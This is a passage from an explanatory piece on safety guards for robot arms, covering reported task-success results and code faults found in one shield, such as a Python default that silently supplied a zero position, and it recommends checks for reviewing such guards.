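A guard can also help the robot continue its task. When Zhong and colleagues ranked the permitted actions by predicted progress and risk, success rose from 55% to 62% and the arm got stuck in 9% of runs instead of 17%. In a simulated task by Liu and colleagues, a remotely operated robot completed the task safely in 5 of 9 runs without their filter and in all 9 with it. Nine runs is a small sample, but the result is plausible because touching the wrong button is unsafe and also ruins the task. Their filter also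 ignores the switch the operator has selected, because the tool could not reach it if the filter treated every object as an obstacle.

### Finding the guard's own faults first

The faults in the shield by Qin and colleagues were all in its code and settings before any robot moved. The missing position came from one line of Python:

```python
position = info.get("ee_pos", np.zeros(3))
```

The function `get` looks up an entry and returns its second argument, here three zeros, if the entry doesn't exist. A reviewer who searched the program for code that sets `ee_pos` would have found none. Using `info["ee_pos"]` instead of `get` would have crashed the program at the first step and exposed the fault.

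Qin and colleagues name two automatic checks that would have caught both main faults. The first runs a known-good movement through the guard and confirms that the guard permits it. A guard with a forbidden zone in the middle of the workspace fails this check at once. The second compares the position the guard receives with the position the simulator reports.

Reading the code reveals more faults. The force limit, which the settings gave in newtons, was actually a second speed limit. The test for the forbidden zone did not account for height. On the two-arm task, the shield monitored only the first arm, which is why 3,973 violations got through. The training software had never connected the shield. A reviewer can find such faults by listing every moving part and limit, then tracing which measurement each check uses and in what unit.

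Since one guard serves every program, reviewing it is more worthwhile than most reviews, and the review should include the fallback. When the tool on Liu and colleagues' humanoid reaches the 5-centimetre limit and the operator keeps pushing, the arm returns to its starting pose. This movement bypasses the filter, so someone has to check its path beforehand. The reviewer should also find out what the motors do if the guard crashes. If they carry on with the last command, a line that exposes a missing position by crashing the program could leave the arm moving into whatever is in front of it.
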